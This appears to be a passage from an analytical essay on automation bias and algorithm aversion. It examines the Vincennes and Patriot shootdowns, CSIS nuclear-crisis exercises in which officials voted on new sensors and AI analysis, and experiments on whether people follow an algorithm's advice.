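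The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an unusual assault over the 4 July holiday weekend. Iranian fighters had flown from the same airfield during a naval battle in April. After Iraq mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, new rules emphasised that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In the month before the shootdown, American ships had radioed challenges to 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners.

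Those figures were a poor guide to the base rate, because ships mainly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air-traffic control in one week that July. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July, and Flight 655 was the first. The ship's identification supervisor looked at the timetable when the aircraft appeared, but no departure was due at that minute.

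### What the tapes recorded and what the crew reported

Aircraft carry a transponder that answers a radio query with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 transmitted the Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit, and the tapes contain no other code for it. But three or four minutes before the launch, the identification supervisor reported the Mode II code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

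He may well have seen a genuine reply from a different aircraft. His device sent queries to a chosen area, and when he selected the airliner's symbol at take-off, that area was around Bandar Abbas. The area did not follow the symbol as it moved towards the ship. It had to be moved by hand, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft did. This explanation fits the tapes, because replies on this device did not always enter the main system.

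The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice network. Another crew member then labelled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screens, where the label looked like any other information from the system.

The crew's altitude reports were less accurate. Flight 655 climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, but several people remembered it descending.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that crew members recalled |
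|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet (one operator); 10,000 feet and falling (another) |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

The figure of 7,800 feet came partly from a reading taken after the shootdown. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea, and Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had remembered this reading as an earlier one. False memory cannot fully explain the reports of a descent, however, because some of the crew called one out before the launch.

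The most influential of these reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was convinced he was tracking an F-14. The figures that reached Rogers over the network were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began calling out updates at every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have called out only the range, which shrinks as an aircraft approaches, and that listeners mistook the shrinking numbers for altitude. He might also have swapped the two figures on his readout. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he already believes.

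Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that they might not have reached it independently. Many consoles shared a voice network, so four people could repeat one person's mistake and appear to confirm it.

Other people in the same room had the right figures. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 over about three minutes. One officer saw the altitude slowly rising, jumped up and told Rogers it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

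On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two operators thought the aircraft was a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular service. Their captain judged it harmless because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's capabilities against ships and past experience. His judgement was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship, but his crew had seen the same climb and type of transponder code.

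### How the displays contributed

Rogers and his senior officers watched the most prominent display in the room, four 42-inch-square screens that showed symbols, courses and labels but could not show current altitude. The screens mistakenly labelled the aircraft "F-14", and its altitude would have cast doubt on that label. To see the altitude, someone had to select the aircraft and read a small block of text on a console. A single reading did not show whether the aircraft was climbing, so the person had to remember an earlier figure and compare the two.

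One screen showed the air corridor as a single line. The corridor was 20 miles wide, and Flight 655 was inside it, a little over three miles from the centre. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centreline and considered the deviation suspicious.

The aircraft's track number also changed. American ships shared information over a data link that gave each aircraft a number, and the Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474. The number became 4131 while the airliner was, as the coordinator recalled, still more than 30 miles away. About two minutes before the launch, another operator selected 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to a different aircraft, 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have received an answer about the wrong aircraft.

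Fogarty ruled out a fault in the data link because no two aircraft had shared the airliner's number at the same time. Someone could still have used the old number, but the evidence for this is thin. The identification supervisor later remembered a speed of 445 knots and an altitude of 7,800 feet, when the airliner was actually flying at about 380 knots. The other aircraft that had the number was flying at close to 445 knots, but its altitude was nowhere near 7,800 feet. The reused number could explain only part of the confusion.

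In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that the operators had been blamed rather than Aegis. Crowe likewise wrote that the system had performed as designed. But he and Fogarty recommended showing altitude information on the large screens, and Fogarty also asked the Navy to find the best way to make the IFF query area follow the selected aircraft. They would have had little reason to ask for these changes unless the design had made the operators' mistakes more likely.

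### The checks that failed on the Vincennes

Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. A jammed gun forced the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment from the desks. Rogers depended on his air-warfare adviser for information about the aircraft. The adviser could have checked the reported descent on the console in front of him but did not. He told investigators, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

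An officer at a second post on the Vincennes might have caught the error, but Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer from that post to the adviser's seat, and a much less experienced officer had taken his place. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought this removed a double check. The adviser also had to radio reports on both the air and surface fights to headquarters. The admiral there approved Rogers's plan to engage the aircraft, on condition that Rogers warn it first. The admiral had no usable live data link, so he relied entirely on what the ship's crew had told him.

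Rogers also counted the aircraft's silence against it. The pilot was probably not monitoring the civilian distress frequency, because he was busy with the take-off and talking to two control centres. The warnings from the Vincennes did not include the airliner's transponder code, so a pilot who heard one might not have realised it was for him. USS Sides gave the code in the last warning on the civilian frequency, but only shortly before the launch. Radio silence, like the absence of radar detections during a missile alarm, is useful evidence only if there was a good chance of receiving a signal.

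Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all considered Rogers's decision reasonable given what his crew had told him, but they disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent had mattered. Crist thought the last of these reports "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and without the F-14 label it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers.

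Fogarty and Crist have the stronger case. Rogers had announced that he would engage at 20 miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, so he might also have waited if he had known that it was climbing. But the procedures put the burden of proof on the airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* covered a press conference at which Crowe said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

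The mistakes also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and travelling at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims.

### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

In a 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as an example of harm from algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

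The evidence from 1988 does not support that description. Crowe explained that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was left to human judgement. The ship's radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same mode and flew along commercial routes. In the U.S. Department of Defense's timeline, people made the identifications. An operator first classified the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, and the crew later changed this to F-14.

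The system held data suggesting that the aircraft was an airliner, but it never displayed that conclusion, so the crew could not have rejected it. Most of the crew misread the computer's figures, failed to look at them or relied on a colleague who had got them wrong, but they did not distrust the figures.

### How Patriot classified aircraft as missiles

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot's main job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, judged the ballistic missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

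The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and had just begun to descend. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The descending Tornado met them, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated a missile coming straight at the battery. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

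The Patriot crew queried the aircraft and received no reply. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working, and ground staff had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the airmen started the engines. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The most likely cause was a failed power supply, which might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for aircraft without working IFF, but the airmen could follow them only if they knew about the fault.

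The crew's query was not an independent check on the software, because both relied on a reply from the same broken transponder. The missing reply had already helped the aircraft meet the criteria for a missile, and it then appeared to confirm that classification. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. However, the codes could have saved the aircraft only if the power failure had left Mode 1 working.

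The lack of a Mode 4 reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, because friendly aircraft might also fail to answer. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war. It said this was not much of a surprise, because the same problem had already appeared in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it properly.

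### One minute, a broad rule and a missing data link

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on the missiles Iraq had or on recognising false alarms. The rules of engagement allowed crews to fire in self-defence at a track that met the criteria.

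The battery was also cut off from much of the information that might have raised doubts. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew contacted battalion headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought a crew with a better view of the wider operation would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The planners of the Tornado's route could also have taken account of where the Patriot batteries were and what their missiles could reach.

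The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names its pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary gives no step-by-step account of the shootdown. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. The Tornado's loss is therefore much better evidence of how a crew came to act on a false classification.

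An American pilot also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy. The Fox News report *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes how a Patriot system wrongly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

With so many friendly aircraft flying, even rare errors were dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 30 days of fighting, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. If each of the roughly 60 batteries could have observed every flight, there were about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and two shootdowns would be fewer than one per million chances.

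When real missiles are rare, broad criteria can make most missile classifications false, even if the software seldom misclassifies a friendly flight. Suppose, hypothetically, that planners expected one real anti-radiation missile during the war, and that the software would recognise it but would also misclassify 1 friendly flight in 10,000. The crews would see about four false missiles and one real one, so a track labelled as a missile would be genuine only about 20% of the time. Narrower criteria that reduced the errors to 1 in 100,000 flights would raise that figure to about 71%, if the software still recognised the real missile. A crew cannot work this out from the symbol on its screen, but the people who set the criteria before the war could at least have estimated it, because they knew roughly how many friendly aircraft would be flying and what missiles Iraq had.

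American and British officials emphasised different causes of the Tornado's loss. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but considered the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss had no single cause. The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, because a battery that relies on working transponders will eventually encounter a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

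### Army and Navy practice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It also covers Tesla's Autopilot and aviation accidents involving Boeing and Airbus. The study found that organisations can use the same technology differently, depending on their protocols, operations, doctrine, training and certification. Choices in any of these areas can build in automation bias. CSET's summary of the study adds that organisations can reduce the bias but may still have accidents.

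According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. A software error could therefore lead to a shootdown within a minute if nobody intervened. On the Vincennes, crew members assigned the aircraft an identity, challenged it by radio and advised the captain, who turned the firing key himself. This gave them more chances than Patriot operators had to question the system's data, but also more chances to misread it, mishear one another or repeat a false report.

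These accidents cannot show which approach is safer, because the systems and the threats differed. A cruiser with Aegis has far more people to interpret its data than a Patriot missile battery does. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's automatic operation would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, when people might not have time to consider each target. The mistake was to use it almost unchanged in a war with a few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. Similarly, the Vincennes was fighting close to a busy civilian airfield with identification tools designed mainly for the open ocean.

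### How much trust explains

Several works connect the Patriot shootdowns with excessive trust in automation, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* counts them among the most tragic consequences of automation bias. The label fits the Tornado's loss in one respect, because the Patriot crew relied on a classification more than its reliability warranted, but it does not explain why they did so. The Army had taught its crews to trust the software, and this battery had little information that could have contradicted it. A more sceptical crew might have waited long enough for the software to correct itself, but would have believed they were risking their own lives.

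"Too little trust" is an even weaker explanation for the Vincennes. Rogers would probably have made a better decision if he had relied on the computer's altitude figure, but he did not decide to disregard it. He was watching another fight and trusted an officer who trusted a petty officer. A general instruction to trust Aegis more would not necessarily have helped, because its screens also showed the mistaken F-14 label. Two more precise remedies would have been to display the rising altitude beside that label and to require someone to check a reported descent before the captain fired.

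In the Patriot case too, narrower criteria for identifying missiles, a working data link or a cockpit warning of the failed transponder could each have prevented the Tornado's loss, even if the Patriot crew had trusted the software just as much. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF test with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Interface design, doctrine and missing checks therefore explain more of the deaths in the two incidents than the operators' attitudes do, although training had shaped the Patriot crews' attitudes.

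The Defense Science Board also recommended giving Patriot operators more control over the system's major actions. The crew of the Vincennes already had such control and still shot down an airliner, which shows the limits of that remedy. A Patriot operator with more authority but no data link would still have had one radar track, a missile symbol and about a minute to decide.

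## Exercises in which officials approved or refused new sensors, 2019

Senior officials sometimes have to decide whether to use a new sensor in a crisis at all, a choice the crews in the Persian Gulf and Iraq did not have. If officials refuse the sensor, it cannot mislead them, but they also lose whatever it would have shown. CSIS and the Nuclear Policy Working Group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this choice for *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, which CSIS published in March 2020. In 2019 they ran eight tabletop exercises, in which people discuss an invented crisis while playing assigned roles. Nearly 150 people took part, from former senior officials to young researchers and military operators.

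### Two crises and two teams

Five of the exercises used a crisis over Taiwan set in 2024. In the scenario, Chinese and Taiwanese warships have come dangerously close to each other in the Taiwan Strait. China demands that Taiwan withdraw its navy from the strait, and extends the zone in which it requires foreign aircraft to identify themselves. Twelve hours before the players meet, US Navy ships near Taiwan report large errors in satellite navigation, and several American satellites stop sending images of the region. The president wants to protect US forces, limit China's influence and reassure allies without intensifying or widening the conflict.

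The other three exercises used a Korean crisis set in 2025. North Korea has attacked a South Korean island and taken 50 marines hostage. Its troops have also crossed the border and hold a ridge 20 kilometres inside South Korea. CSIS added that American reinforcements were 30 days away. The president wants to restore the previous situation without a large conventional war and without North Korea using nuclear weapons.

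In each exercise, a technology team played the intelligence and military staff who collect information. It chose tools and targets, combined them into a "collection plan" and briefed the plan to a policy team, which played the senior officials who advise the president. The policy team discussed and voted on each proposal, and could attach conditions, which CSIS calls guardrails. The technology team could answer questions but not vote. For the purposes of the exercise, every tool was available and ready for use, but players could still doubt that it would work.

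### How the policy teams voted

| Tool | Approved, China | Approved, North Korea | Examples of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | Send a diplomatic message with the launch; watch naval forces first and nuclear forces last |
| Crewed stealth aircraft | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 | Stay out of Chinese airspace |
| Drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 | Stay out of the adversary's airspace; make clear that a swarm is unarmed |
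| Underwater drones | 9 of 15 | 1 of 3 | Stay outside territorial waters |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 | International and contested waters only |
| Cyber intrusion through an unknown software flaw | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Collect only, without doing damage; consider saving the flaw for later |
| AI analysis | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | Test it before the crisis; operators must already have high confidence in it; give allies the results but not the methods |
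| Small sensors planted on land | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | Have allied special forces plant them; inform the ally first |

The same kind of tool could come up for a vote several times in one exercise, so three North Korea exercises produced 25 votes on drones. In total, the policy teams approved 45 of 76 proposals in the China scenario (59%) and 33 of 48 in the North Korea scenario (69%).

Some approval figures differ between CSIS's text and its table. CSIS writes that the policy teams never approved crewed aircraft in the North Korea scenario, but its table lists one approval in three. For underwater drones in that scenario, the table lists one approval in three across all types, while the text gives three in four for one type alone. For small satellites in the China scenario, the text gives approval rates of 50% for one type and 75% for another, which cannot combine to give the table's 6 out of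 8. The figures for other drones match. The AI figures appear only in the table, so they cannot be checked against the text.

In both versions, whenever the policy teams approved a tool that could have entered the adversary's airspace or waters, they forbade it to do so. They were more willing to send sensors into areas that China or North Korea had only recently claimed or seized, and preferred to do so openly. They distrusted secret missions because an adversary who discovered one might be surprised and mistake it for an attack.

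The teams also treated aircraft as riskier than underwater drones. Shooting down an aircraft is a public act, and the teams feared it could force the United States to respond. If an adversary sank an underwater drone, the United States could deny it was American, and news of the loss was less likely to spread on social media.

In the China scenario, the policy teams approved a "net" of stationary or slow-moving underwater drones all four times. These drones would listen for passing ships at narrow points in the sea. An autonomous underwater drone with advanced sensors would have gone closer to the adversary and supplied far more useful information, but the teams approved it only a third of the time in either scenario.

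### The gap between technical and policy teams

These decisions consistently surprised the technology teams, who considered them "irrational" or too cautious. Many of the tools were already common in conventional wars, and the technology teams expected them to work as intended. The policy teams thought the tools were more likely to fail. CSIS attributes some of this difference to age and experience, because policy team members often knew less about the technology.

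Unfamiliarity with the technology explains only part of the officials' hesitation. The policy teams asked what they could learn from a tool that they could not learn from a less risky one, and what it would cost. The technology teams often could not answer in detail. Without those answers, even an official who knows a lot about drones has good reason to hesitate.

The teams also disagreed about what sensors were for. The technology teams saw them as a way to collect information and were largely indifferent to how their use would look, while the policy teams spent much of their time discussing what each deployment would signal to the adversary. When the technology teams recommended small satellites as a safe backup for the ones that had stopped working, the policy teams worried about how China would interpret a launch in the middle of a crisis. The technology teams almost always advised against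 crewed aircraft because drones could collect nearly everything at less risk, but some policy teams wanted to send pilots because it would show resolve.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and this changed the discussion in a later session of the China exercise. The policy team decided that the United States should fly crewed, non-stealth aircraft into the contested area before sending any drones, because China might find a drone too easy or tempting a target. CSIS suggests that this was recency bias, or giving too much weight to a recent event. That may be so, but the shootdown was also relevant evidence, because it showed that a government might attack a drone in disputed circumstances and the players had few other cases to learn from.

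### Information complexity

In the CSIS report, Hersman, Younis and colleagues describe three ways in which new sensors could cause escalation. In provocation, an adversary interprets information gathering as an attack or preparation for one. In entanglement, the two sides cannot separate conventional dangers from nuclear ones, for example because one satellite serves both kinds of mission. The third is information complexity, the "inability to seek, manage, and interpret information effectively". They expect it to be a problem when data comes from unfamiliar technology and is "neither easily understood nor highly trusted".

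The theory begins with overload, in which new sensors deliver more data than people can absorb. The quality of that data may also vary in ways they cannot see. Officials may then fail to decide in time, which CSIS calls decision paralysis, and in a crisis the adversary continues to act while they wait. CSIS cites an experiment on simulated command tasks in which participants did no better when they received additional relevant information. They also said they understood the situation less well and trusted their teammates less.

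Officials who do reach a decision may rely on what they already believed. With many streams of data, they can find something to support almost any expectation, and unrelated events can seem to form a pattern. CSIS cites an example from the political scientist Paul Bracken. During the Suez and Hungarian crises of 1956, Soviet naval exercises, the crash of a British jet in Syria and mistaken radar reports of Soviet movements had separate causes, but together they gave the false impression that the Soviet Union was about to intervene in Egypt.

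Beliefs about technology can bias decisions in the same way. CSIS divides decision-makers into sceptics and "true believers". Sceptics risk algorithm aversion. They may never ask for good data, or may discard it because it comes from an unfamiliar source. An AI system may be useful because it finds patterns that human analysts miss, but a sceptic may dismiss its warnings because they rest on those unfamiliar patterns. True believers risk automation bias, because they accept the system's output even when its complexity makes an independent check nearly impossible.

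Some scepticism comes from senior officials' need to justify their decisions to legislators, allies and the public. CSIS describes their fear of being "black boxed", or having to defend a decision publicly when they cannot explain or reveal the information behind it. An official might think an AI warning is probably correct and still refuse to act on it, because "the software found a pattern" would not satisfy a parliament. People may also hold machines to a stricter standard than colleagues. CSIS notes that they tend to see human conclusions as easier to explain, and to overestimate how well people can explain their own reasoning.

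One weakness of the theory is that it fits almost any result. Unfamiliar technology makes sceptics more distrustful, but CSIS also cites research on a "technology effect", in which people associate technology with success, especially when it is unfamiliar. Either reaction is plausible, so a researcher would have to measure people's attitudes before showing them the data to predict which will occur. The published votes don't include such a measure.

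### Whether opacity or fear of provocation decided the votes

The votes can still help to show whether officials refused a tool because they did not understand it or because it might provoke the adversary. If lack of understanding had been the main obstacle, the policy teams should have refused AI analysis often. CSIS found that the teams generally distrusted new and unfamiliar tools, yet they approved AI analysis eight times out of nine, a higher rate than for any other tool in the table.

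Unlike most of the other tools, AI analysis does not have to cross a border. It works on data that other sensors have already collected, so the adversary has nothing to discover or shoot down. CSIS did not list intrusiveness among the main risks of AI analysis or small satellites. The policy teams approved these two tools in 20 of 23 votes (87%), compared with 58 of 101 votes (57%) for the other six kinds, most of which CSIS rated as intrusive. CSIS rated high-altitude pseudosatellites (drones that can stay above one area for weeks) as intrusive, but the policy teams approved them five times out of six after discussing them with the technology teams.

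Approvals for cyber intrusions rose from 4 of 7 in the China scenario to 3 of 3 in the North Korea one, although an intrusion is equally hard for an official to understand in both. Several players thought that North Korea had already resumed hostilities, so they had less to lose by provoking it. One of them said it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about its nuclear weapons. Approvals for planted sensors also rose, from 1 of 4 to 2 of 2. But players approved drones at about the same rate in both scenarios and surface vessels at a lower rate in the North Korea one, so the comparison supports the provocation explanation only weakly.

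Opacity still mattered, however. Hersman and Stadler (2019) published their first impressions, *When Is More Actually Less?*, in August 2019, after five of the eight exercises. They reported that players had hesitated to trust AI, small satellites, pseudosatellites and advanced stealth. The conditions attached to the AI votes reflect that hesitation. Some policy teams wanted software that had been tested before the crisis and operators who already had high confidence in it. These teams still had doubts about AI but relied on other people to resolve them. If a real adviser had replied that nobody had tested the software in such a crisis, some approvals might have become refusals.

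The AI that CSIS had in mind sorts images, intercepted signals and other data and flags items for human analysts. Its example was Project Maven, a US military programme that helps analysts find objects in drone footage. An official can approve such a tool expecting analysts to catch its mistakes. Approving software that sends warnings directly to the president's advisers would require much more trust.

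Above all, the policy teams were voting on whether to use a tool, which is easier than deciding whether to believe it. An official who approves AI analysis can still ignore its findings later. The Vincennes's captain had to decide whether to fire after his crew reported an F-14. No team faced a similar decision, such as whether to alert its forces after the software flagged a missile launcher. Nor did the players have to defend a decision in public, so the votes do not measure how strongly officials fear being "black boxed". Under one of the teams' conditions, allies would have received the results of AI analysis without the methods, and would have had to justify their own decisions with information they could not explain.

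The sample is also small. The policy teams approved 61% of the proposals that did not involve AI. If each of the nine AI proposals had had the same chance of approval, the teams would still have approved at least eight of them about 8% of the time. Even this calculation assumes that the votes were independent, although people in the same room voted on several proposals and influenced one another.

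The votes suggest that fear of provocation influenced officials' decisions about what to collect more than opacity did. That conclusion is reasonably secure for the underwater drones, because the teams knew they were refusing the more informative option. It is more tentative for AI, because the votes did not test whether officials would have believed its results. CSIS says the exercises offer a deeper understanding of how people decide in nuclear crises, but it did not design them to hold conditions constant or to produce replicable, quantifiable data. Controlled experiments, which vary one condition at a time, are better suited to measuring how opacity affects trust.

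### The risk of refusing information

Hersman and Stadler thought that too much caution might be more dangerous than too little. Officials who refuse to collect information may have to act without it and misjudge what the adversary is doing. CSIS likewise warned that gaps in information could lead to surprise, miscalculation or a failure of deterrence. Even when policy teams in the exercises badly needed to know what the adversary's leaders were deciding, they tended to reject attempts to observe its command systems because they could find no reliable way to avoid the ones that controlled nuclear weapons.

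The invented missile alarm from the earlier sections shows how harmful a refusal can be. In a crisis, the chance of attack fell from 91% to 9% when an independent second sensor detected nothing. Officials who had refused to deploy that sensor would still put the chance at 91%.

The same example also shows why a refusal can be right. Over 10,000 crisis days, there would be about 10 real attacks, and the first sensor would raise about one false alarm, which the second sensor would expose. But if the second sensor's presence frightened the adversary into even one additional attack in that time, the benefit would disappear, assuming that acting on a false alarm would do as much harm as an attack. This leaves out the second sensor's help in detecting real attacks, which would count in its favour. Still, the policy teams were not irrational to ask about provocation before they asked about data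 quality.

The officials could only guess at the size of that risk. They used internationally recognised borders to judge what would provoke the adversary. CSIS points out that this assumption may reflect Western values and that an adversary may not share it. China might be just as angry about a drone in waters it had recently claimed as about one over its mainland. Hersman and Stadler thought China had probably not worked out its own limits in detail, in which case even excellent intelligence could not have revealed them.

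Another drawback of choosing the least provocative tools is that a policy team that approves AI analysis but refuses drones may receive more reports without gaining much new evidence. AI analysis can find something that human analysts overlooked and compare data from many sources, but it cannot provide independent confirmation because it does not add a new sensor.

### What the researchers recommended

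CSIS made four recommendations:

- Bring technical and policy staff together before a crisis, through training, exercises and everyday use of the new tools.
- Plan for conventional and nuclear dangers together, because the same sensors now serve both.
- Discuss technology and warning with allies and potential adversaries, to learn what each side would find threatening.
- Design sensors and procedures so that officials can disclose what they are doing, share the results and use a deployment as a signal.

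The exercises give the first recommendation some direct support. Policy teams at first doubted small satellites and pseudosatellites, but approved them more readily after the technology teams answered their questions. In a real crisis, there may be no time to answer such questions. The recommendation to make disclosure easier follows from the teams' preference for open collection. Easier disclosure would also help officials who have to defend a decision publicly, although they would still need a way to explain findings from AI.

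The case for training is less direct. CSIS cites experiments by Morewedge and colleagues (2015) in which computer games with personal feedback reduced six common biases, such as looking for evidence that confirms an existing belief, by more than 30% immediately and by more than 20% up to three months later. Reducing these general biases may help an official interpret a sensor's report, but it does not show how often the sensor is wrong.

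In 2019 Hersman and Stadler wanted policymakers to encounter new tools early so that they would be more likely to trust and use them. In the 2020 report, Hersman and colleagues wrote "trust and use them appropriately", which is a better aim because training had led the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system too much. Officials who try out a new sensor before a crisis should see its false alarms and missed detections as well as its successes, and learn the conditions in which each occurred.

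## Experiments on whether people follow an algorithm's advice

The players in the CSIS exercises voted on whether to use new tools, but they never had to decide whether to accept a tool's output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested that later decision on about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they were representative only of urban adults.

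The two researchers chose a task that fairly junior military personnel would do, identifying aircraft with an adviser's help. They saw no reason to expect such personnel to do it differently from anyone else.

### One trial, step by step

Participants first learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then completed five practice rounds with clear images, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and some or all of a distinguishing feature was hidden.

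Suppose the participant decides that an aircraft is friendly. A message then reports that a team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, has identified it as an enemy. The message adds that this adviser either has "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or is still being tested and trained. The participant sees the first answer again and can keep or change it. In about one round in nine, the participant instead learns that the team could not make contact, and the first answer stands.

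The experimenters randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct. As a result, the advice was right only about half the time, even when it came from an adviser with extensive testing, and participants could not tell this from the messages.

### Which answers count as bias

An answer can be evidence of one of the two biases only when the advice contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with military cadets and sorted the possible outcomes into four categories.

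| First answer | Advice | What the participant does | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the wrong answer | Automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the right answer | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the right answer | Correct use |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the wrong answer | Algorithm aversion |

These categories are cruder than the definitions of the two biases. Someone who always follows a system that is right 95% of the time will follow wrong advice 5% of the time, but this does not mean they trust the system too much. A single wrong change is therefore an error, but wrong changes are evidence of bias only if they are more common than the system's reliability would justify. Participants had to guess that reliability from one sentence about testing.

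Horowitz and Kahn used a simpler main measure, the share of rounds in which people changed their answer after receiving advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. That share was 23%. It shows how readily people defer to an adviser, but does not separate changes that corrected a mistake from those that introduced one.

### How experience with AI changed the answers

Horowitz and Kahn expected deference to the algorithm to rise and then fall as people learned more about AI. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that complete beginners would distrust the algorithm, people with some knowledge would trust it too much, and the most knowledgeable would know when to question it.

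They scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining familiarity with the subject, experience with programming and AI applications, and two quiz questions. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both questions entirely right. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest background score changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to a peak of 25% among people with higher scores, then fell to 16% at the highest score.

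The fall at the end is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The model's published coefficients give 16% for a score of 1, but the highest score in the study's summary table is 0.86, for which they give about 19%, almost the same as for beginners. The theory describes beginners as averse to AI and experts as appropriately cautious, but counting changed answers cannot distinguish the two groups if they change their answers equally often.

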